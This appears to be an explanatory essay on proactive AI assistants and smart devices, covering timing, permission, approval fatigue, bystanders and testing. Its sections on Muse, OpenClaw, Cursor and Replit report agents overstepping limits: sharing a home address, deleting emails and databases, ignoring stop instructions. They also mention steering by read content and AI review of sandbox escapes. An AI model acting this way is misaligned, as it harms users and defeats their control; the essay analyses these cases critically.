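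Yes-or-no labels also hide how often either choice would be fine. Liu and colleagues report that in ProactiveBench's test set, the assistant had to propose something at about 24% of events, and any proposal was wrong at 14%. At another 37%, annotators accepted both silence and at least one proposal. A gate can hardly make a mistake at those events unless its user has a strong preference that the annotators didn't share.

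### Will better models solve the problem?

The optimistic argument is that bad timing should mostly disappear as models improve. It rests on the claims that assistants speak at the wrong moment because they misunderstand the situation, that newer models understand more, and that a device can observe enough to tell when help is welcome.

Misunderstanding explains some of the errors, but many look more like a habit of speaking. In Pei and colleagues' test, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or did too much. Qwen3.8-27B held back in only 0.4% of its responses, and people accepted 55% of them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash held back in 30% and had the highest acceptance rate of the ten models, 73%. Habit can also make models do too little. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice needs that users don't mention, attributes one shortfall in initiative to models' default behavior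 rather than a limit on their ability. This evidence is modest, because the dialogues are synthetic and a language model scores them. Still, training away a habit should be easier than teaching a model something it can't understand.

There is good evidence that newer models do better. Claude Opus 4.7 raised far fewer false alarms on ProactiveBench than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17 percentage points in Pei and colleagues' test. Size alone seems to matter less. Umapathi trained models with 2, 4 and 27 billion parameters in the same way, and their scores were all within 0.01 of one another. These models are small by current standards and were trained on few examples, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

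The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a device can observe enough. Suppose that 60% of people in a certain situation want help and 40% don't, and nothing the device has recorded distinguishes them. Without learning more about the person, no model can do better than to speak every time and be wrong 40% of the time.

This is the argument that missing knowledge of the user will limit even excellent models. It holds only if people differ in what they want and the situation itself doesn't show those differences. The office workers who rated their own interruptibility certainly differed, but they were often in different situations. Yang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. When they removed the descriptions of the user from both training and testing, one model's accuracy at deciding when to help fell from 87% to 81%, and from 83% to 72% on a smaller set with real video and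 audio.

Talukder and Haque found almost the opposite. Giving their separate gate a profile of the wearer raised its F1 only from 0.793 to 0.798, a difference that chance could explain. The profile mattered much more for what the assistant said. Removing it cut the share of exactly worded hints from 29% to 5%.

The labels probably account for much of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues' annotators added a description of the user when they thought the situation needed one, so a model without it lacked relevant information. The profiles in Talukder and Haque's test contained facts and events from the wearer's life, which help with finding a forgotten name but are little help in judging how much the wearer minds interruptions. The language model that labelled the pauses judged when a hint would help, not whether that particular wearer would welcome one, so its labels can't be used to test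 whether a gate has learned individual tastes.

Better models will probably eliminate many obviously unhelpful interruptions, such as offering help to someone who has only switched windows. They should also learn more from the same history of a user's choices, which is the aim of the general user models and simulated personas. But someone who has decided to work out a recipe alone tonight, and has told nobody, will look the same to a model as someone who is stuck.

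## Permission: what a device may do on a guess

Even an assistant that nearly always guessed correctly would not be entitled to act on every guess. Suppose Daniel has signed a contract with a new employer, told two friends that he is quitting on Friday, and saved a resignation letter in his drafts folder. On Friday afternoon the letter is still there. His assistant has read all of this and estimates a 99% chance that he wants to resign today. Its estimates are well calibrated, but it still shouldn't send the letter.

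The assistant's *confidence* is its estimate of how likely Daniel is to want something done. *Authorisation* is his permission to do it for him. An assistant can have either without the other. If Daniel tells it to archive anything that looks like a newsletter, it may archive an email that it is only 60% sure is one, because he has accepted that it will make some mistakes.

Sending the letter is hard to undo. Daniel's manager might accept his resignation at once, and an apology on Monday wouldn't oblige her to take him back. A mistake could also leave him without a job, since the new employer may have phoned that morning to withdraw its offer. If assistants sent the letter for 100,000 people in Daniel's position, about 99,000 would save a click and about 1,000 would resign from jobs they meant to keep.

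The expected-utility rule can account for all of that. If Daniel gains 1 unit when the assistant sends a letter he wanted sent and loses 1,000 when it sends one he didn't, the assistant should send the letter only if it is at least about 99.9% sure he wants it sent, so 99% is too low. Daniel could answer a question in a few seconds, so the assistant should ask.

But the letter is also written in Daniel's name, which the rule handles less well. Only Daniel, or someone he has appointed, can resign from his job. Being completely certain of his plans wouldn't give a colleague or the assistant the right to send the letter.

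A defender of the rule could reply that the assistant has estimated the wrong probability. It should estimate whether Daniel wants it to send the letter now, without asking, and the chance of that may be only 3%. Assistants should make that estimate, but it turns permission into one more thing to guess, and an assistant that has misunderstood Daniel's plans may also misjudge how much freedom he would give it. A bank doesn't let a cashier take money from a customer's account just because the cashier feels sure the customer would agree. Explicit permission also leaves a record that Daniel can check if something goes wrong.

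People don't have to spell out every permission in advance. If a pipe bursts while the owner is on a plane, a device that can shut off the water should probably do it. Waiting would ruin the floor, the owner can turn the water back on later, and hardly anyone would object. Daniel's letter is different because it can wait until he answers.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have long had a scale for how much a machine leaves to a person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, roughly as follows.

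| Level | What the computer does | Where an assistant's behavior fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Offers all the options | |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggesting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Preparing something, then waiting for approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acting with a cancel window |
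| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Acting silently |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Acting silently |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

Preparing an action is hard to place on the scale. An assistant that writes an invoice and leaves it in the drafts folder has done most of the work, but on the scale it has only made a suggestion, which is level 4. If the user can send the invoice by tapping "approve", the assistant is at level 5.

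The most important step on the scale is probably from 5 to 6, because an assistant that gets no answer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, of which the user wants 950, and the user sees 70% of the proposals in time and always judges them correctly. With a cancel window, all 950 wanted actions happen, but so do 15 unwanted ones. If the assistant has to wait for approval, no unwanted actions happen, but 285 wanted ones are delayed. The cancel window is clearly better for actions like dimming lights, but clearly worse for actions like sending a resignation letter.

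The scale describes how much the computer leaves to the person, not what happens if the computer is wrong, so it can't show this difference. Alexa's Hunches moved several levels up the scale when Amazon let users have it act without asking, a change that matters far more for a front door than for a lamp.

Parasuraman and colleagues made the scale more useful by applying it separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These resemble the steps of sensing, inferring, deciding and acting. A designer can therefore let an assistant read and analyse email at a high level of automation but keep it at level 5 when it sends a reply.

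### A wave and a private conversation

In two well-known failures, a device that had permission to obey a command inferred one that nobody had given. People could silence the Nest Protect smoke alarm by waving at it. This feature was sensible because cooking often sets off alarms, and people who can't easily silence them sometimes take out the batteries.

In April 2014 Nest stopped selling the alarm. Its chief executive, Tony Fadell, said Nest had found in laboratory tests that a combination of circumstances might cause the alarm to detect an unintended wave, which could delay the warning in a real fire. Nest had received no reports of this happening to a customer. It remotely switched off the wave feature in alarms connected to the internet, and a formal recall in May covered about 440,000 units.

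A smoke alarm that can be silenced with a wave may also go quiet when people fan smoke or hurry children out of a room. Suppose that out of 1,000 alarms, 990 are caused by cooking and 10 by fires, and that the device detects a wave equally often in both cases. It will be right to go quiet 99% of the time, and all of its mistakes will happen during fires. If the harm of silencing the alarm in a fire is 10,000 times as large as the benefit of silencing it over burnt toast, the device needs to be about 99.99% sure that there is no fire before it goes quiet. A button is safer because people rarely press one by accident while escaping a fire.

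Asking wouldn't have helped much, since nobody should have to answer a smoke alarm's questions during a fire. Asking is the usual safeguard for less urgent actions, but it can fail, as it did with an Amazon Echo speaker in 2018.

An Amazon Echo recorded a couple in Portland, Oregon, talking at home about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle, who phoned and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. Amazon said the Echo had misheard one word as "Alexa" and part of the conversation as a request to send a message. By its account, the Echo then asked aloud who the message was for, mistook more of the conversation for a name in the contact list, asked whether that name was right, and misheard something as "right". The wife told the television station KIRO 7 that she hadn't heard the Echo ask anything.

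Amazon called the sequence unlikely, but the four mishearings weren't independent. Once the Echo had wrongly treated a private conversation as speech addressed to it, it processed whatever the couple said next as a possible answer. If the mishearings had been independent, each with a one-in-100 chance, the sequence would happen about once in 100 million opportunities. If the first had a one-in-100 chance but each later one then had a one-in-ten chance, the sequence would happen about once in 100,000 opportunities, which is often enough to matter when millions of homes have the device.

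A confirmation question adds little protection if the device uses the same faulty speech recognition to interpret the answer. Amazon's question was especially weak because "right" is a common word in conversation. A tap on a phone would have been much better evidence of consent, though someone who was cooking would have lost the benefit of hands-free use. The Echo could also have required the user to repeat the contact's name, and treated anything else as a no.

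### Where OpenAI's dots have to stop

OpenAI's dots can do far more than send a voice message, so OpenAI had to decide which actions to leave to the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025), the company's earlier agent asked permission before "actions of consequence". That agent worked on tasks its user had given it, but a dot can also find its own. When a dot asks for approval, the user may therefore have to decide whether the task is worth doing as well as whether the dot has done it properly.

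When a dot isn't working on something for its user, it looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) notes that OpenAI calls this "proactive research". The dot uses read-only tools for this research, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that it can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser while doing it.

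To follow up on what it has found, a dot must pass what OpenAI calls "a separate check before dots act". Purchases also need the user's approval. For the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or moving money, the dot hands control back to the user, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* (2026). Moving money here presumably means something like a bank transfer, since dots can make approved purchases.

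On December 2, 2026, OpenAI also let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

| Action | What the dot may do | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for ways to help | Reads connected apps by itself and reports what it selects | 8 or 9 |
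| Following up | Must pass a separate check, and may need approval | Varies |
| Signing in to a website | Needs approval, then stays signed in | 5 the first time |
| Making a purchase | Needs approval | 5 |
| Changing a password or moving money | Hands control to the user | 4 or lower |

In OpenAI's example, which Reynar quotes, an early tester's dot detected that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. This is a good division of labor because the dot did the tedious part and the tester only had to check the result. It works less well if he approves a wrong amount without noticing, which is probably more likely when the invoice arrives finished than when he types the figure himself.

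Much of what users like about dots seems to come from read-only research. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of such agents describes switching on a dot, giving it no further instructions and being "honestly amazed" by what it noticed. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that an assistant can be useful on its own initiative without being allowed to change anything.

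The sign-in rule is less convincing. Approval normally covers one proposed action, but approving a sign-in makes many others possible. Someone might let a dot sign in to a pharmacy's website to check when a parcel will arrive, then forget that it has access. The dot would still need approval to buy anything there. Whether it could change the delivery address would depend on the separate check and on the limits the user had set, for instance in Custom Rules. KBY Technologies considers permissions that "grow quietly" a bigger risk than a rogue assistant, and recommends starting with a single app.

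Ortiz also reports that OpenAI has added a view of a dot's background work, where users can stop or redirect it. The view makes it easier to catch a long task that is going wrong, but it can't recall a message the dot has already sent.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "an extension of you", which makes it harder to separate what the dot did from what its user said. Anyone who gets a message from a user's own account will reasonably assume the user wrote it or at least read it. OpenAI is also testing specialist dots with their own identity and credentials for companies. A supplier who gets an email from one can tell that it came from software. The email might still commit the company to something, but the supplier wouldn't mistake it for a particular employee's words.

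### Muse, OpenClaw and unwanted actions

An accurate guess may not be enough to justify acting without permission. TechSpot reports that Meta's Muse, another always-on agent, gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person to come over. If the user was selling something, Muse may have been right that the buyer would eventually need an address. But sellers often want to choose who comes to their home and when, and many would rather meet in a car park. Muse couldn't take the address back once it had shared it, so it should have asked first, even if it was nearly certain.

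A user's permission isn't always enough either, because a shop can refuse to deal with an assistant that the user has authorised to spend money. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, leaves more of these decisions to its owner. It can check at regular intervals whether anything needs attention. The owner chooses which accounts and tools it can use, and can require approval for commands. This suits people who understand the settings, though even an expert can get them wrong.

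*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) recounts an incident from February 2026 involving Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting, but it started deleting her emails in bulk. By her account, her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of their conversation, and it lost that instruction in the process. It kept deleting emails after she told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

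Yue had clearly withheld authorisation, but only in an instruction that the agent had to retain and follow. Lambert argues that a control should be kept separate from the thing it controls. In Lambert's own assistant, the software around the language model enforces the rules. If that software refuses to delete an email until the owner presses a button, the model can't delete it alone, even if it has lost the instruction to ask first.

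Coding agents have caused more expensive damage. Lambert reports that in April 2026 a company founder said an agent in the programming tool Cursor had deleted his company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) lists a July 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit ignored 11 warnings, written in capital letters, not to change anything.

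These cases show how agents exceed their permission, and that telling a model not to do something is a poor substitute for making it impossible. They do not show how common such accidents are, because nobody reports the many times when nothing goes wrong. Nor do they show how often agents act at the wrong moment, because both agents were working on tasks that someone had given them.

More capable models won't necessarily be better at staying within their permissions. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about the model's behaviour. TechSpot reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful when a website fails to load, but it can also lead an agent to work around a rule the user wants it to obey, which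 is dangerous.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that acts unprompted can also be steered by parties whose content it reads. OpenAI admits that its own protections reduce this risk but don't remove it.

### Approving without reading

The simplest way to prevent unwanted actions is to require approval before each action. An assistant that must always ask doesn't have to judge which actions are important, and Muse's handling of the home address suggests that assistants can judge this badly. The user also remains responsible for what happens, which was Ben Shneiderman's main concern in 1997.

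These advantages depend on people reading what they approve. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading after too many requests. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied a system that showed people the permissions each app requested before they installed it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list in both a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered three questions about what the permissions meant. Google later changed Android to ask for sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera, when an app first needs them.

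Digital Applied cites a better-known figure from a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million browser warnings. When Chrome warned people that it couldn't verify a website's identity, they continued 70.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks, because many of those websites were harmless but badly set up, so someone could read the warning carefully and still sensibly continue. In the same study, people continued past only a third of similar warnings in Firefox, and about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing. People do respond to warnings, especially when they are well designed and usually right.

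Most of an assistant's approval requests are for something the user wants, which encourages people to stop reading them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the problem in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. By default, Codex could work freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted set of files and commands, but had to ask before doing anything outside it. Many of its requests were for mundane things, such as running a simple script. This frustrated users, and some switched to a mode with no restrictions. Those users ended up with less protection than a rule requiring fewer approvals might have given them.

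OpenAI's solution was to have a separate AI agent review the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under the old system, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, which would take two hours at ten seconds each.

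The reviewer's 99% approval rate suggests that the job would be dull for a person. They would find something to refuse only about once in every hundred requests, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. The rate doesn't show that people approve without reading, because the reviewer is a program.

Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped, so it could still miss serious ones. It also checks whether an action looks dangerous, which works well for catching a stolen password or a deleted database but would help less with Daniel's resignation letter. The letter is an ordinary email to his manager, and only Daniel can authorise it.

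An assistant can prevent more mistakes by asking the user about fewer actions. In an invented example, an assistant plans 100 actions a day, and one of them is a mistake.

| Over 100 days | Asks about everything | Asks about the 10 riskiest a day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes among them | 100 | 80 |
| Share the user reads properly | 20% | 90% |
| Mistakes the user stops | 20 | 72 |

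This depends on whether the assistant can tell which actions are risky. If the 1,000 requests included only 20 of the mistakes, the user would stop 18, slightly fewer than if they had been asked to approve every action and paid little attention.

Digital Applied proposes sorting actions by whether the user can undo them. Microsoft similarly recommends human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, though it hasn't measured how much this helps. Reversibility is a good starting point because software can often determine it. For example, an archived email is easy to restore, but a deleted database with no backups is not. Reversibility is too crude to use alone, though. A 40-cent parking payment can't be undone, yet few drivers would want to approve every one. And an assistant can delete a chat message after the other person has read it, but that doesn't undo the embarrassment.

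For small, repeated actions, people can give permission once, with limits. A driver might let an assistant pay for parking up to $10 a day until the end of the month. This is much safer than general permission to spend money and less tiresome than 30 separate requests. The expiry date matters because people forget what they have allowed. For example, they may forget that a dot is still signed in to a pharmacy.

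Other actions should need approval every time, however often the user has said yes before. An assistant that has sent 200 routine replies with its user's approval has good evidence of how that person declines a meeting but hardly any of how they would end a friendship, even though it would use the same "send" button for both.

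## Whose preferences count: households and bystanders

Daniel's resignation letter needed only his permission. But many devices affect several people, so there may be no single "user's preference" to follow.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with a learning thermostat. Ana likes 72°F in the evening and Ben likes 66°F. She gets home at six and turns the heating up, and he gets home at seven and turns it down. A thermostat designed for one user will learn to heat the flat to 72°F at six and let it cool at seven. It will predict every adjustment correctly but leave the disagreement unresolved. If Ben gets tired of turning the heating down, the thermostat will settle on 72°F because Ana is more persistent.

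A different problem arises when a device senses or affects a *bystander*, a person who did not choose it. For example, the host of a party wants a camera to record clips of everyone dancing, but one of the dancers has told her employer that she is ill. The host's preference is clear, but the dancer could lose her job.

How much people can do about a device depends on their relationship to it.

| | Can see | Can change | Can refuse |
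|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The settings and whatever the device has saved | Everything | By switching it off |
| Other resident | The device, and the app if the owner shares it | The dial or switch, and any shared settings | By persuading the owner, or unplugging it |
| Guest | The device, if they notice it | Usually nothing | By asking the host, or leaving |
| Passer-by | Perhaps a lens | Nothing | By taking another route, if they know about it |

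A resident without the app has less control than one who has it, even over a thermostat with a dial. If only Ana has the app, Ben can turn the dial, but she can delete his change from the schedule that evening. In nearly all the households in Yang and Newman's study of the Nest thermostat, a man was mainly in charge of it, though this doesn't show whether anyone else at home minded.

### Combining preferences

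The thermostat could ask Ana and Ben what they want and compromise. If each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal temperature, this setting makes their total discomfort as small as possible:

Temperature = (A × 72 + B × 66) / (A + B)

A and B are the weights given to Ana's and Ben's discomfort. With equal weights, the answer is 69°F. If Ana feels the cold twice as badly, it is 70°F, but Ben may not accept that she does.

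Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Ana can get her 72°F by claiming to want 78°F. Ben can then claim to want 60°F, which brings the setting back to 69°F but leaves a false preference stored for each of them.

Taking the median avoids this. If three housemates want 66, 70 and 72°F, the median is 70°F, and it stays at 70°F even if the third asks for 90°F instead. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels. With only two people, there is no middle preference, but they can agree on a neutral figure to count as a third vote. If that figure is 68°F, the thermostat is set to 68°F, and neither Ana nor Ben can gain by exaggerating. They still have to agree on the neutral figure, and Ana may object that 68°F is closer to what Ben wanted.

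A camera can't record someone halfway. Let b be what a good clip is worth to the host, c the bother of deleting a dull one, and d what a guest loses by being in any clip, good or dull. If the camera adds up everyone's gains and losses, it should record when the chance of a good clip is above

p* = (c + d) / (b + c)

Suppose b is 1 and c is 0.1. If no guest minds, the threshold is about 9%. If one guest loses 0.5, it rises to 55%, and if she loses 1 or more, the camera should never record her. Google Clips had no way to estimate d. It learned which faces its owner saw often, but a familiar face may belong to someone who hates cameras.

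Even with a good estimate of d, this method would let a host who wants the clip enough override the guest's objection. If the clip is worth 10 to the host, a guest who loses 1 raises the threshold only to about 11%. But a guest who says "please don't film me" is withholding permission, and how much the host wants the clip doesn't change that.

The camera could instead give each guest a veto. At a party of 30 where each guest has an independent 5% chance of objecting, there is a 79% chance that at least one will, in which case the host gets no clips. A camera that left out only the people who objected would be fairer to everyone else, but it would have to recognise their faces.

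### What camera wearers kept to themselves

In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) had 36 students wear a phone around the neck in their ordinary lives for most of a week. The phone took pictures at regular intervals, and the students could pause it or delete the last 15 to 60 minutes of pictures. They also reviewed the pictures and marked any they would not be comfortable sharing with close friends and family, other friends and family, classmates and co-workers, or everyone.

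The students were willing to share 92% of the pictures with all four groups and withheld about 4% from all of them. For a sample of the withheld pictures, the researchers asked why, and students could give more than one reason.

| Reason for withholding a picture | Share |
|---|---|
| No good reason to share it | 36% |
| Objects in it | 31% |
| Where the camera took it | 23% |
| People in it | 18% |
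| It would have been embarrassing | 5% |
| It would have violated someone else's privacy | 4% |

The objects were often computer screens. Students shared 87% of pictures that showed a screen and 95% of those that didn't, but whether a picture showed people made almost no difference. The students seem to have been more careful with their own information than with other people's faces.

Participants did protect some bystanders by pausing the camera. They paused it about twice a day on average, mostly for bathrooms or places that banned recording. About 5% of pauses were to avoid photographing someone nearby, and another 5% were because of nudity. The researchers had told participants not to record in places such as dorm rooms without consent, so some of the restraint came from that instruction.

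A few groups had to decide together whether to allow the camera. One professor held a vote, and the class agreed to allow it. Two students got consent from the other members of their sorority houses. A vote settles the matter quickly, but people who vote against the camera are still photographed if they lose.

No student reported a conflict with a bystander, and 24 of the 36 said nobody had asked them to stop recording. But one student's roommate was uncomfortable with the camera and avoided the student for the rest of the study. A device that counted only requests to stop could easily have missed the roommate's discomfort.

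These bystanders had unusually good warning, because the phone hung from a bright red lanyard with a sticker that read "photography in progress". The researchers also heard about bystanders only from the wearers, who may not have noticed everyone who turned away.

Camera glasses are much harder to notice. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 potential bystanders in China about six imagined situations, from a street to a gym. On average, wearers considered recording reasonable in all six. Depending on the situation, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would do something about it. Most would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop.

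People are probably more willing to object to recording when answering a questionnaire than when they are in a gym, and the people who wore cameras in Hoyle and colleagues' study met little open opposition. But the studies differ in country, year and type of camera, and people can't object to being recorded by glasses if they don't notice the recording.

Wearers who were more familiar with camera glasses worried less about other people's privacy, but bystanders remained worried however familiar they were with them. A company that relies on its most experienced customers to judge whether its glasses bother anyone will therefore underestimate bystanders' concern.

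### Does a recording light amount to consent?

Camera glasses often have a small light that comes on during recording. Someone might argue that a person who sees the light and stays has agreed to appear in the video. That argument needs four premises:

1. The bystander notices the light.
2. The bystander understands what the glasses are doing.
3. The bystander can object or leave without giving up much.
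4. Anyone who understands this, and stays anyway, has agreed.

Many people doubt that bystanders will notice the recording lights on smart glasses. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought the lights were sufficient. Common complaints were that the lights were too small, invisible in bright surroundings and easy to cover. Manufacturers could fix some of this with a stronger signal, and 72% of the bystanders favored a sound. But a beep in a hospital waiting room, for example, would also disturb patients who don't mind being recorded.

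People can learn what a device's signals mean over time, as they did with the red light on a video camera. But the light shows only that the camera is on, not whether software is identifying faces or where the video will go. Bystanders also wanted significantly more control over sharing than wearers were willing to give them.

A bystander can leave more easily on a street than while waiting to see a doctor. In most of the situations, 10% to 15% of bystanders said they would simply accept the recording, but 35% said they would in a work meeting. Wang and colleagues suggest that workplace pressures may discourage people from resisting. If so, acceptance is weaker evidence of agreement in work meetings, where it is most common, than in the other situations.

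People can agree to a photograph without signing a form. Someone who joins a group and smiles at a raised phone has clearly consented. The raised phone also gives others time to step aside, but glasses can start recording at a quiet word or a touch. Glasses that decide for themselves when to record make it even harder for people to step aside in time, because the wearer doesn't know when to warn them.

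Of the students in Hoyle and colleagues' study, 40% thought a wearer needed bystanders' consent in public, and 56% thought bystanders should be told what the device was doing. In private spaces, the figures were 61% and 67%. A noticeable light on the device could help inform people on a street, but it doesn't establish consent, so it wouldn't satisfy the students who wanted consent in private spaces.

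Wang and colleagues also had ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, assess 12 ways of protecting bystanders. Some would let bystanders refuse with a gesture or a badge, but that leaves the work to people who never wanted the camera. Glasses could instead stop recording automatically in a changing room, which requires no effort from anyone but depends on the glasses recognising the room. Wang and colleagues recommend simple signals in public, negotiation in places such as offices, and automatic protection in the most sensitive places. This division is sensible, but they haven't tested it in use.

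### Ring's Search Party

Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, announced a feature called Search Party in September 2025. When someone reports a missing dog, nearby outdoor Ring cameras search their recordings for it, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. If a camera finds a likely match, the camera's owner gets an alert with the footage and can share or ignore it. Search Party can also watch for wildfires.

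Consumer Reports explains that Ring turned the feature on by default. The cameras search without asking their owners each time, but the owners decide whether to share anything. The search is therefore near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, while sharing is at level 5. Ring assumed that all owners would want to help instead of estimating whether each one would.

There is a good practical case for that default. Suppose a lost dog passes ten cameras, and any camera with the feature on will spot it. If only 5% of owners turn the feature on, the chance of finding the dog is about 40%. If 90% leave it on, the chance is almost 100%. Owners also have little reason to look for a setting that helps only other people's dogs. But the default works because people rarely change settings, so leaving the feature on is poor evidence that an owner approves of it, and some of that 90%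 will never have heard of it.

Ring's chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, told the newsletter pogueman, in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, that the company had sent tens of millions of people several emails about Search Party, its feature for finding lost dogs, and got no pushback. But GeekWire reports that having the feature on by default raised privacy concerns when it launched. According to T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs*, the emails said "You can always turn off Search Party", and users guessed from this that it would come on automatically. People shouldn't have to infer that a feature will be on from an offer to turn it off.

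The larger reaction came in February 2026, when Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, which DW says nearly 125 million people watched. The advertisement showed cameras across a neighborhood tracking a lost dog. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that viewers called it sinister, wondered whether Ring would use the cameras to track people, and said they would turn the feature off.

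Stromberg (2026), in *The “Search Party” Backfire*, calls the advertisement "a rare moment of corporate transparency". On that view, people learned more from 30 seconds of television than from months of emails. Siminoff said people objected because they are scared of AI and misunderstood how the feature works. Both explanations could be true, and the timing mattered too, because the government's use of facial recognition in immigration enforcement had already alarmed many Americans.

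Four days after the outcry, Ring cancelled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells license-plate cameras to police, saying the work would have taken more time and money than it expected. The cancellation did not address the complaint, because Flock had no part in Search Party. Search Party kept running, and Siminoff had no intention of shutting it down, though he said he would have changed the advertisement to show an owner receiving an alert and choosing whether to respond.

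He also defended it by saying "It's your camera. It's your data." This is a fair answer to owners who feared that Ring would hand out their footage, but not to a neighbor walking past, who has no setting to change. Owners who turn off Search Party stop only their own cameras from searching, and they will still appear in recordings from the house across the street.

Siminoff said more than 100 customers had got their dogs back in the first 90 days. Ring later opened the search to people without a Ring camera, and Android Authority's *The Ring app is now a must-have for all dog owners* gives a rate of more than one dog a day since launch. Neither figure accounts for dogs that would have come home anyway.

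Another Ring feature, Familiar Faces, affects passers-by more directly. It identifies people whom the owner has named, and to do that the camera has to scan strangers' faces too. Only the owner can choose whether to use the feature, so a courier delivering a parcel has no say in it. In June 2026, *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported on a class action alleging that Ring collects visitors' facial data without their consent.

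### What wearable owners say they want

Qualcomm surveyed more than 12,000 people in six markets who owned wearable devices or planned to buy one. Gangwar (2026), in *Qualcomm survey unsurprisingly finds people want AI agents on their wearables*, reports that around 70% wanted an AI agent they could talk to that would manage their devices, apps and everyday tasks. Nearly half were interested in AI that learns their routines and acts on them unprompted. An assistant that acts on request seems to appeal to more people than one that takes the initiative, although people may find either harder to live with than they expect.

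Qualcomm sells chips for wearables, and its survey questions partly served its marketing. *个人AI在智能可穿戴设备中的兴起* (Asghar, 2026), by the company's head of wearables, reports that 77% of respondents were more willing to use such devices when told that Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips powered them. The survey is better evidence of which ideas attract likely customers than of what people in general want.

About 60% of wearable owners wanted their data kept private or shared only with their approval. Gangwar sees a conflict here, because an assistant that keeps asking permission can't be very proactive. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since permission to share data is different from permission to act. A watch could learn when its owner goes running and suggest leaving early to avoid rain, without sharing that routine with anyone.

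Asghar likewise recommends processing sensitive data on the device, which Qualcomm's chips are designed to do. Yet in July 2026 he told Semafor that Qualcomm was helping its customers design wearables that send data back to the companies that make them. Those companies could ask the owner for permission. A friend whose voice is in the recording would need to be asked separately, and might object even if the recording never left the owner's device.

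## Testing whether a device acts when it should

Suppose a bedside lamp is meant to turn itself off when its owner falls asleep. A tester could check that the software turns the lamp off whenever the sensor reports sleep, that the sensor reports sleep only when the owner is asleep, or that she wants the lamp off while she sleeps. The lamp can pass one test and fail the next. Its software may respond correctly to a sensor that can't distinguish sleeping from lying still with a book. A better sensor may ensure that the lamp goes off only when she is asleep, but she may want it on for a child who comes in at night.

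If a lamp is meant to turn off when its owner falls asleep, an engineer can check its software without meeting her. Checking the sensor requires an independent record of when she slept. Only she knows whether she wants the lamp off, and the lamp's data may never show it.

### Checking rules against a property

A set of trigger-action rules may fail only in one unusual sequence of weather and errands. Nobody can try every sequence in a real house, but a program can check them all in a simplified model of the house. The user states a *property*, something that should always be true, and the program looks for any sequence of events in which it could become false under the rules.

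In 2019 Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap*, described a program that does this and then repairs the rules. One of their properties is "the window should always be closed when it is raining". AutoTap translates it into *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G(weather.raining → window.closed)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". A single moment of rain with the window open makes the whole statement false.

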